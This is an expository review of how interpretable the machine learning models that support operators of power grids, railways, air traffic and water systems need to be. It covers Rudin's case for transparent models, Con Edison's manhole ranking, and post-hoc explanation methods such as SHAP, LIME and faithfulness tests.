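# Interpretability requirements for machine learning that supports human decisions in critical infrastructure

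## Machine learning in power grids, railways, air traffic and water systems

Presidential Policy Directive 21, a US government order, defines critical infrastructure as systems, networks and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety, according to the summary in OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*. Power grids, railways, air traffic control and water supply all fit this definition. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past data instead of receiving it from a programmer. Engineers are now using it to help run all four kinds of system, in daily operation in some places and in trials in others.

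That process produces a model. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand, for a given purpose, how the model gets from inputs to outputs. Both the person and the purpose matter because an engineer who must approve a model before it goes live has weeks to examine it on a test bench, while a dispatcher answering an alarm may have five minutes.

### What an operator does

An operator is the trained person who runs an infrastructure system in real time and is responsible for the decisions made. AEMO's *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller*, a profile of one controller at Australia's electricity market operator, describes a typical twelve-hour shift. The shift starts with a briefing from the outgoing colleague and ends with another briefing. In between, the controller dispatches generation, keeps voltage and security within limits, manages outages, responds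 to incidents, and works out which of the next day's planned outages are likely to go ahead.

Britain's National Energy System Operator divides similar work among teams by time horizon, as its *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* explains. A forecasting team starts predicting electricity demand weeks in advance and refines its forecast up to a day ahead. A strategy team plans from 24 hours to four hours ahead, working out which circuits and power stations will be available. The energy team balances supply and demand over the last four hours, minute by minute and down to the second.

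Rail dispatchers watch traffic around the clock and change a train's speed, path or platform when something goes wrong. The Swiss network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals and carries about 1.32 million passengers a day, according to *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024). In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split a block of airspace between two controllers and when to merge it again.

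### What a trained model is

A very small model shows the principle. Suppose a utility forecasts tomorrow's peak demand, in megawatts, with the formula

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the number of degrees by which the temperature will fall below 15 °C, and x₂ is 1 on a working day and 0 otherwise. Training means searching for the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², as small as possible over past days. Say the search ends at 30,000, 800 and 4,000. For a working day at 5 °C the forecast is 30,000 + 8,000 + 4,000 = 42,000 megawatts. Anyone can read what the model does: each degree of cold adds 800 megawatts. This is a transparent model, one whose actual workings a person can read.

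A neural network computes many weighted sums in layers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. A large network has millions of weights or more. An engineer can inspect every weight, but the effect of each one depends on the others and on the input, so no short statement like "each degree adds 800 megawatts" holds across cases. People who want to understand such a model's output usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. This explanation may not match what the model actually computes, and the degree to which it does is called faithfulness.

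Grid companies came to this problem late because for decades their main form of AI was the expert system, a program of rules written by specialists. Expert systems remain common in commercial grid products, according to the position paper by Mussi and colleagues, but renewable generation has made grids harder to describe by hand and pushed researchers towards models that learn from data. These models are vulnerable to distribution shift, a change that makes the cases met in use differ from those in training and testing. Written rules share this weakness only in part. For example, a model trained before a region filled up with rooftop solar panels will be used on days unlike any in its records.

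### Four uses, and the time each allows

**Forecasting.** NESO's control room uses a tool called Quartz Solar to predict how much solar power Britain will generate. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes a model that combines satellite images with weather data, updates its forecast every minute and looks up to 36 hours ahead. Engineers use the forecast to decide how much spare generation, or reserve, to hold, and may have a day or only minutes to act on it. If the forecast is too low, they pay for reserve they don't need, and if it is too high, they must buy replacement power at short notice. On 8 July 2025 solar output reached 14,023 megawatts, so a 5 percent error would have been about 700 megawatts. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) reports that the tool is 2.8 times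 as accurate as NESO's earlier ones and saves at least £30 million a year. These figures come from the tool's developer and its customer, but they are consistent with how forecast errors normally cost money before they interrupt supply.

**Fault detection.** K-water, South Korea's public water company, analyses the vibration of its pump motors in real time. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists the faults the system looks for, including a misaligned shaft, a bad bearing and cavitation (bubbles that form and collapse in the pump). This kind of wear usually develops slowly enough for a crew to inspect the pump, so they have hours or longer to decide what to do. Missing a fault can lead to a broken pump. A false alarm wastes an inspection, and after too many of them a crew may stop believing the model even when it is right, which is called under-reliance.

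**Recommending an action.** The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes a model that recommends how much reserve British control-room engineers should hold. The engineers choose how much risk to accept. Holding enough reserve for 999 outcomes in 1,000 costs more than holding enough for 99 in 100, and the tool shows them this trade-off as conditions change. Its designers also required it to show what contributes to each recommended figure. Engineers have hours to decide on reserve, but other decisions allow much less time. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, gives minutes for a rail emergency or a sudden staff shortage in air traffic control, and one or two hours for airspace changes that supervisors can foresee. The danger with recommendations is over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong.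 An operator who trusts a bad recommendation on a congested power line may skip the manual step that would have prevented a wide outage.

At K-water's plant in Hwaseong, sensors send data to the control system, a model trained on three years of data calculates the best settings, and the software itself turns pumps on and off. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the plant, reports that AI also runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. In a summary, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the chemical dosing rates as minimal, though the plant still has 25 employees. Settings can change from moment to moment without a person's approval, so a wrong dose goes into the water unless an alarm or an employee catches it.

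### Who acts on the output

A model provides decision support when it informs a person or recommends an action and the person decides. It operates autonomously when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. The same trained model can be used in either role.

There is a range of arrangements between the two. For railways, Mussi and colleagues describe joint systems, in which the dispatcher and the software check each other's proposals, and highly automated systems, which detect a problem, choose a new schedule and carry it out while a supervisor adjusts the priorities. For airspace, they place "management by consent", in which the software acts only with human approval, below full automation, in which people can only revise a plan already in force. They also concede that nobody has settled how far human oversight is feasible in practice. This matters for the definitions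 above because an operator who has thirty seconds and no means of checking a recommendation is formally the decision-maker, but the arrangement behaves much like an autonomous one.

### The N-1 rule and topology control

Power grids are the clearest example of a system where recommendations are hard to judge by eye. Every line has a limit on how much power it can carry, often set by heat. Current warms the conductor, which expands, and protection equipment eventually disconnects it. Lines must stay below their limits when everything is in service, and under the N-1 rule the grid must also survive the loss of any one of its N elements, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

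Two identical power lines that can each carry 100 megawatts are within their limits when they share a load of 120, with 60 on each. If one fails, the other must carry all 120. It then overheats and disconnects too, and the power shifts to other lines, which may also overload. The N-1 rule therefore limits the pair to a total of 100 megawatts, half of their combined capacity.

Topology control means relieving overloaded power lines by changing how lines are connected inside substations. Many substations have two busbars, the metal bars to which lines and generators attach, with a switch that joins them. Suppose lines A and B run from one substation to a city that needs 150 megawatts, and each line can carry 80. Line B has twice the reactance (roughly, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance) of line A, so line A carries 100 megawatts, 20 over its limit, and line B carries 50. The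 operator opens the switch, which leaves line A and a 75-megawatt generator on one busbar, and line B and a second 75-megawatt generator on the other. Each line now carries 75 megawatts, so the overload is gone, and no power station has had to change its output or cut off customers. But if line A then fails, its generator is disconnected too, and reserves on the city's side of the grid must replace 75 megawatts at once. Whether opening the switch was a good idea therefore depends on those reserves, which a diagram of the substation doesn't show.

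Switching is attractive because the alternatives cost more. Operators can redispatch, paying some power stations to produce more and others less, or in the worst case shed load by cutting customers off. Switching can also be quicker. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs. If a line will disconnect 20 minutes after the alarm and a power station takes 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose redispatch, but 18 minutes to choose a switching action that takes two minutes.

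A substation with two busbars and n connections has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible arrangements, so one with eight connections has 128, and ten such substations together have about 10²¹. Many of these are useless or forbidden, but no simulator can test the rest before the deadline. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid and gradually chooses those that score well more often. Once trained, it can propose a switching plan quickly enough for the operator to test it in a conventional simulator.

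### A common description for three networks

Railways and air traffic control face the same kind of problem as power grids. AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air traffic service, compared decisions in the three fields. In each, a disturbance affects a network with limited capacity, and several operators with competing objectives must respond before a deadline. There are far too many possible actions to list.

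*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) builds a general design from this comparison. The operator and the software both receive the state of the network and exchange proposals through an interface. A monitoring function tracks the software's behaviour, and a regulatory officer checks the final decision against agreed measures. The interface can explain an output, let the operator explore alternatives, prompt the operator to reflect, or show the operator habits in their own past decisions. Only the first of these is explanation in the usual sense, which suggests that making a system understandable involves more than having it explain itself. The paper demonstrates the design only by mapping it onto an existing framework, which cannot show whether operators make better decisions with it.

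### How far adoption has gone

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning. Recommendation tools are newer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter the control room of a transmission grid. More are planned. NESO's modernisation plan, the *Volta programme*, extends machine learning from forecasting to dispatch decisions, and Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In air traffic, supervisors still divide up the airspace without an integrated decision-support system.

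Direct control by machine learning is most advanced in South Korean water treatment. K-water planned to extend the Hwaseong system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. Daejeon scheduled automatic dosing of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump and settle, for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. K-water reports that chemical costs fell by more than 4 percent and electricity costs by more than 5 percent. A World Economic Forum award citation, reproduced in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, gives reductions of 19 percent in chemical use and 10 percent in power use. These figures suggest savings, but the size is uncertain because one source measures costs, the other measures quantities, and they may cover different periods.

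Regulators have limited knowledge of how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days, which suggests that it did not already have one. The utilities' own records may be little better. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert's view that few utilities could trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. Wilden also names outputs that nobody can audit as one obstacle to wider use. Security agencies have issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical plant.

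The broadest warning comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a US policy institute. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that adoption of AI is outpacing the means of guarding against its risks. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course, and they want safeguards now, while changes are still affordable. Their forecast rests on an analogy, and the evidence so far is mixed. Hwaseong has handed its dosing over to AI, but most of the grid tools above still leave the decision with a person. The comparison does seem right about timing, since it is far easier to demand an intelligible model before a control room depends on it.

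Uncertainty estimates may be a safeguard in addition to an intelligible model. The grid assistant that AI4REALNET proposes would attach a confidence level to each alert, and a solar forecast can come with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Such numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 90 percent probability happen about 90 percent of the time. An operator can use a calibrated number without knowing anything about the model's weights. How much of a model must somebody understand before an operator acts on its output, or before a utility lets it act alone? Can a statement of uncertainty replace some of that understanding?

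## Models that a person can read

Many models fall somewhere between a demand forecast with three weights, which anyone can read, and a network with millions, which nobody can, so "transparent" needs a more exact meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it always arrives at the same solution.

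### A tree, a points score and a long sum

Suppose a water company wants to predict which pumps will fail within a month. A short decision tree might work like this:

1. If the pump vibrates at more than 7 millimetres per second, predict a failure.
2. If it doesn't, but the bearing is hotter than 80 °C and the pump is over 15 years old, predict a failure.
3. Otherwise, predict no failure.

A technician can work through this tree in seconds and knows what each question means, so the tree is simulatable and decomposable. The training is harder to vouch for because many programs grow a tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates failed pumps from healthy ones, then the best question within each group, and never revise earlier choices. Each step is simple, but the result may not be the best tree of its size, and a few extra records can change the first question and everything below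 it.

A points score adds up whole numbers. Say a pump gets 2 points for high vibration, 1 for a hot bearing and 1 for being over 15 years old, and loses 1 if a crew overhauled it in the past year. With a total of s points, the risk of failure is

1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

so totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean risks of about 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. An old, vibrating pump fresh from an overhaul scores 2, or 27 percent. This model can have all three of Lipton's properties, provided that software found the points by solving the underlying optimisation problem exactly. If an engineer got them by rounding the weights of some other model, nobody knows how far they are from the best ones.

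The three-weight demand forecast could be extended to 500 terms, with temperatures from many weather stations, types of day and past loads. If there are enough past days and no input duplicates a combination of others, exactly one set of weights gives the smallest squared error, and a computer can find it directly. The training is therefore well understood, and each weight has a meaning. But at five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 42 minutes to calculate one forecast. Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a huge linear model or a very deep tree.

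Even the individual weights can mislead. If two neighbouring weather stations record almost the same temperature, weights of 2,000 and −1,200 megawatts per degree of cold give almost the same demand forecast as a single weight of 800. An engineer who looked only at the second station's weight would conclude that cold weather lowers demand.

The opposite case is a sum of three terms in which each input combines hundreds of sensor readings. A person can do the arithmetic in a minute without learning anything about the pump. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, defines a simulatable model as one that also has the other two properties. This convention is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it has to check what the inputs mean before calling a short model simulatable.

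How readable a model is also depends on whether someone needs to follow one output or the whole model. A decision tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions. A technician checking a single alarm answers at most ten of them, while an engineer approving the tree for use must consider them all. No standard test exists for either task. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting the correct answers. A utility could run a similar test on its own staff.

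### Rudin's argument for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where a wrong decision can do serious harm, people should build a transparent model instead of explaining an opaque one. She counts a model as opaque if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

The argument starts from the limits of post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, and if people could understand the copy, they could use it instead of the original. A readable explanation of an unreadable model must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one output in ten, and the user doesn't know which outputs those are.

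An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using factors the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions even though the model never uses race. Similarly, if a model predicts cable failures from electrical load, "it is summer" might explain most of the predictions, because load peaks in summer in many cities. An engineer who believed that explanation might wait for autumn instead of taking the useful step of moving load to another cable.

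This premise is strongest against a second model meant to stand in for the whole of the first, such as a decision tree trained to copy a network. It is weaker against an explanation of a single output, which can leave things out without being false. Rudin replies that such explanations often leave out too much. A heat map over a photograph shows which parts a network uses but not how it uses them, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look nearly identical for the same photograph.

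### Why an accurate transparent model often exists

None of this would help a utility if the transparent model were much worse. Rudin's second premise is that often it isn't, and the reasoning rests on the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, which she calls the Rashomon set. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f on the data, f* the model with the smallest error and ε a small tolerance. The set is then

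R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Suppose the water company tests its models on 400 pumps and the best one is right 90 percent of the time. With that many pumps, chance typically moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points, so the company can hardly tell this model from one that is right 89 percent of the time. Any sensible tolerance would therefore include both models in the set.

When data are limited and noisy, many models can predict about equally well. Rudin suspects that this set of models is often large, because neural networks, large collections of trees and other methods often score about the same on the same data even though they work differently. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some functions that a short tree or a points score can approximate closely, and that tree or score then belongs to the set too.

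This makes an accurate transparent model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Where measurements are precise and the true relationship is complicated, few models may come close to the best, and there is no reason to expect any of them to be short. The set also limits what people can learn by reading a model. If one accurate model relies on a pump's age and another on its bearing temperature, reading either shows how that model reaches its output but not what makes pumps fail.

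Somebody still has to find the short model. Rudin describes a search that minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to make the model one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01, a tree with 4 end points and 10 percent errors scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. One with 12 end points and 7 percent errors scores 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19, so the search prefers the smaller tree. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.104 and 0.082, and the larger tree wins.

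The best readable model is hard to find because there are so many candidates. A points score with 20 inputs, each worth a whole number from −10 to 10, has 21²⁰ possible versions, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Newer programs avoid trying every candidate by proving that whole groups cannot contain the best one. One such program, CORELS, took under a minute to find the best short list of rules for predicting rearrest in a Florida county. The list has three rules and uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use.

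Short models also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. If people mistype one entry in 100, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5 percent for a form with five entries. Operators can also see what a short model leaves out. A dispatcher who knows that a crew is working next to a line can check whether a points score includes that fact, and adjust the estimated risk if it doesn't.

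### Who has to prove what

Rudin concludes from these premises that whoever wants to use an opaque model should bear the burden of proof. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. In her work, which includes energy reliability, she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one.

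The stronger rule depends heavily on what "equally well" means. A model that is right in 99.9 percent of the hours in a year is wrong in about nine of them. If one model makes those errors on mild spring nights and another makes them when the grid is close to its limits, the second is much less safe, even though their average accuracy is the same. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to specify the test, including the rare conditions that matter most. The weaker version leaves more room for judgement because the buyer sees both figures and can ask when the errors occur.

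### Objections and replies

Rudin's argument for interpretable models is hardest to apply to images and raw sensor signals. A solar forecast may start from satellite pictures and a fault detector from thousands of vibration readings per second, and a short rule about a few pixels or readings would be meaningless. Rudin accepts this and points to a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of its training images. For a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a clay-colored sparrow and then add up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on, though they are harder to train. A version for pumps could match a new vibration signal to recordings of known bearing faults. Only the final addition would be decomposable, because a trained network still computes the similarities. An engineer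 could therefore see which recording matched without being able to work out why.

Transparent models also take more work. Experts have to decide what would make a model readable in their field, the optimisation is harder, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. This seems right for a large grid operator but is less obvious for a small water utility with no data team.

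It may be possible to automate some of that work. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) presents a method for building finite-state machines from data. These models describe equipment as a list of states and the transitions between them. Engineers can trace and check them, but writing them by hand is slow. The method reduces each sensor signal to a few typical levels, groups signals that move together or follow each other after one or six hours, and records which state tends to follow which. The grouping is essential because, with three levels each, the 55 signals from the heating and hot-water network in the study would have about 10²⁶ possible combined states, while a group of five signals has 243. The article presents the result as a demonstration of feasibility.

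Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match deep networks, and that this processing can make the models as hard to understand as the networks. In one study of medical records, linear models came close to neural networks only by giving up decomposability. The network at least starts from readings that a doctor would recognise. A utility that asks for a short model could gain very little if it ends up with five inputs that none of its engineers can interpret.

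He also warns against giving up predictive power too easily. In medicine, a transparent model might win doctors' trust now but hinder better care later, and a demand for transparency can simply reflect an institution's dislike of new methods. How much this matters depends on how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a transparent model.

### What readability costs in accuracy

A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that many comparisons between models are fair, since they may compare a 1984 tree-growing method with a modern deep network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three properties, makes a fairer comparison in this respect. It limits the depth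 of ordinary trees and includes GOSDT, a newer method that searches for provably minimal trees.

There is little direct evidence from infrastructure. The clearest figure comes from Rudin's older work on New York's power grid, where the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Reading the results and correcting the data made far more difference, and the most accurate models they found had only a few meaningful inputs. In a case like this, readability raises accuracy because people can see mistakes and fix them before the next round.

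The figure has limits because it comes from the leading advocate of transparent models, predates most of today's deep learning, and concerns tabular records, where her argument is strongest. A gap of 1 percent can also matter in practice. On a very sunny day in Britain, an extra error of 1 percent in the solar forecast can mean about 140 megawatts of replacement power. A readable model may be just as good as an opaque one for ranking old cables but a poor choice for a solar forecast, where engineers can check the output against the meter every day.

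### Ranking New York's manholes

Con Edison, New York City's power company, operates the world's largest underground electrical system. At least 5 percent of the low-voltage cables in Manhattan date from before 1930. When their insulation breaks down, a manhole can start to smoke, catch fire or explode. In 2004 the company and Columbia University began testing whether old records could predict failures across the grid. Many of Con Edison's engineers at first thought this was unrealistic for manholes. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe the work in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*.

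Nobody had collected the records with prediction in mind. The most important were trouble tickets, which dispatchers typed while handling incidents. Dispatchers spelled "service box", a type of underground structure, in at least 38 ways. The cable records came from the accounting department, and the first attempt to link cables to manholes matched only about half of the cables. The team corrected spellings, allowed for mistaken block codes and, where several manholes were possible, chose the nearest, since main cables are short. These changes raised the share of linked cables to about three-quarters. Roughly 5 percent of the linked cables were impossibly long, which helped the team find the remaining errors.

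The team also had to decide which tickets described serious events. Each ticket had a code for the type of trouble, but the codes often disagreed with experts' judgement. The researchers instead used clues in the text, such as the length of the note, the phrase "SMOKING LIGHTLY" and any mention of cable sizes, which suggested that a crew had replaced a cable. They first tried to predict events about 60 days ahead and failed. Insulation can take months or years to break down, so they settled on a year.

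The model is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x)

Each h is a fact about manhole x, such as how many cables enter it or how many past events involved it. The manholes with the highest totals go to the top of the list. Training compares every manhole that had a serious event with every one that didn't, and adds a penalty when the one without an event has the higher total.

Mistakes at the top of the list matter most because crews start there. The training method, called the P-Norm Push, therefore adds up the penalties for each quiet manhole separately and raises each total to a power p. Suppose one quiet manhole wrongly outranks ten dangerous ones, while ten others each outrank one. A simple count gives ten errors in both cases. With p = 4, the first case adds 10⁴ = 10,000 to the overall penalty and the second adds only 10, so training concentrates on removing the false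 alarm near the top. The actual method uses a smooth version of this count that has no false low points where the search could get stuck.

In Lipton's terms, the manhole model is decomposable and its training is well understood. Whether a person can step through it depends on how many terms it has. A related model that ranks the large feeder cables uses about 300 inputs, so it is closer in size to the 500-term forecast than to a points score.

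For the test, the team ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using complete data up to 2007 and partial data for 2008, then checked the list against serious events in 2009. Eighteen manholes had such events, and 8 of them were in the top 10 percent of the list. A random list would have placed about two there, and the chance of getting eight or more by luck is less than 1 in 5,000. With only 18 cases, the true share of such manholes that the top 10 percent would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. The top 10 percent contained 2,721 manholes, and only about 1 in 340 of them had a serious event that year. The list is good enough for choosing where to inspect first, but not for justifying a street closure.

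*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a manhole-ranking model that Con Edison wanted to be both accurate and intuitive. Engineers needed to know why a manhole ranked where it did, but before the project, studying a single manhole took days and the result was still incomplete. The researchers built a tool that gathered the raw and processed records for any manhole into one report, along with the reasons for its rank. Engineers could use it to spot manholes that ranked high only because of bad data, and inputs that seemed predictive but weren't.

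Neutral cables, which normally carry no current, were one such input. Manholes with a high share of them had often had serious events, but crews had added the cables during repairs afterwards. A high share was therefore evidence of a past fire and not necessarily of a future one. In other parts of the project, confusion between time zones made some effects of a failure appear to come before it, and models that used them made perfect predictions. Both mistakes would have made a model look accurate on past data, so only a person who knew what the inputs meant could notice them.

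*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The proposal is aimed at deep networks, but the manhole project also meets its standard. By 2011 Con Edison could use the models to schedule inspections and repairs in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, as *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) describes. *Reactive point processes* (2015) later refined the predictions by letting the effect of a past event fade with time.

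The same paper reports that Con Edison's policy was to inspect each manhole every five years. At that pace, an engineer who doubts a ranking has time to read the report and the old tickets it is based on, unlike a dispatcher who has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

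## Explanations of models that nobody can read

A neural network that recommends switching actions has no short list of questions or points to read, so engineers who want to know why it produced an output usually turn to one of four main kinds of post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. A local surrogate imitates the model near a single case, a counterfactual shows what change would have altered the output, and distillation approximates the whole model with a simpler one. Rudin warns that a readable account of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere, which is a reason to examine how each method works and where it tends to fail.

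### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a network estimates the risk that a pump will fail within a month. The estimate is 0.1 for a typical pump, 0.3 if only the temperature is high, 0.2 if only the vibration is high, and 0.7 if both are high. An engineer looking at a pump with both readings high wants to know how much each contributed to the extra 0.6.

The answer depends on which reading one adds first. If temperature comes first, it adds 0.2 and vibration then adds 0.4. If vibration comes first, it adds only 0.1 and temperature adds 0.5. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a game among its players, is the average over all orders:

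temperature: (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35

vibration: (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25

The shares correctly add up to 0.6, but they don't show that half of the increase (0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3) appears only when the pump is both hot and vibrating. A different network, with risks of 0.45 for heat alone, 0.35 for vibration alone and 0.7 for both, would produce the same shares even though heat and vibration don't interact in it. The difference matters to the engineer because bringing the temperature back to normal would lower the first network's estimate to 0.2 but the second's only to 0.35.

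For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to evaluate. With 300, the number in the New York feeder-cable model, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. SHAP, a popular family of programs for this calculation, therefore takes shortcuts. KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample of sets and works with any model, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them exactly.

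A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so somebody has to decide what v(S) means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main options. One is to fill the gaps with readings from other pumps, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a cold bearing inside a very hot casing. Another is to use only readings that usually accompany the known ones, which is more realistic but hard to estimate. The two give the same shares only if the inputs are independent, which sensor readings from one machine rarely are.

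The shares also depend on the pump used for comparison, which above was a typical one. If the comparison is with a pump that is already hot, temperature gets a share of zero and vibration gets all of the remaining 0.4. This might be the better comparison in a heatwave, when every pump is hot and the crew wants to know which to visit first.

### Imitating the model near one case

LIME, the best-known local surrogate method, works in four steps:

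1. Make many altered copies of the pump's readings.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results.

The weights of that sum are the explanation, and they depend on what counts as close. If all four combinations of heat and vibration count equally, the fitted weights are 0.35 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley shares. If the fit excludes the most distant combination, in which both readings are normal, the weights become 0.5 and 0.4. These correctly predict what happens when one reading returns to normal, but they imply that a cool pump with normal vibration has a failure risk of −0.2. Each pair of weights reasonably describes a different neighbourhood.

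*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) notes that LIME's explanations can be unstable. LIME's straight-line approximation may also fail if the model bends sharply near the case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* recommends measuring how closely this approximation matches the original model near the case, since an explanation based on a poor match reveals little about the model.

Sometimes the method produces no explanation. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts disturbances in electrical signals by type. For 86 of the 150 signals, LIME gave every part a weight of zero. A penalty in the surrogate that pushes small weights to zero probably explains much of this, and other settings might have done better. But a maintenance engineer who received a blank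 explanation wouldn't know whether the settings or the network caused it.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the output

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes counterfactual methods as looking for the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. If the pump alarm sounds at any risk above 0.5, either of two changes would have prevented it. The estimated risk would have been 0.2 with a normal temperature and 0.3 with normal vibration. The alarm therefore needed both readings to be high, which the Shapley shares did not show.

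Deciding which change is smallest is difficult because a computer can compare 10 °C with 2 millimetres per second only after somebody has put them on a common scale. Without further limits, the computer may also propose a change that no crew can make, such as reducing a pump's age by ten years. Even a feasible counterfactual only shows what would change the network's output, which may not repair the machine. For example, a fan blowing on the temperature sensor would silence the alarm but leave the bearing just as worn.

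### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An inspector will probably accept a heat map that highlights the crack in a photograph of a train wheel, even if the network relied on a chalk mark that a mechanic left beside the crack. Tests that score a heat map by its overlap with the areas experts marked therefore measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

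Researchers have no true explanation to compare with, so they test whether the model behaves as it should if an explanation were right. The simplest test is to delete inputs in order of their supposed importance and record how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the original parts back. Both tests can mislead because they use inputs unlike the training data. When a stretch is cut out of a vibration signal, for example, the output may fall because the signal is strange rather than because the missing part was important.

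A retraining test avoids this problem. Researchers remove the highest-ranked inputs, train a new model without them, and check whether it loses more accuracy than a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen inputs. The test requires a full training run for every comparison, and it evaluates new models instead of the one used in the control room.

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers is a quick test of an explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a technique for making heat maps, failed this test. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be useless.

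The most convincing test, where feasible, is to plant a clue, because engineers then know in advance what the explanation should point to, at least for that clue. For example, they could add a faint mark to every training photograph of a damaged wheel, confirm that the network has learned to rely on the mark, and check whether the explanation points to it.

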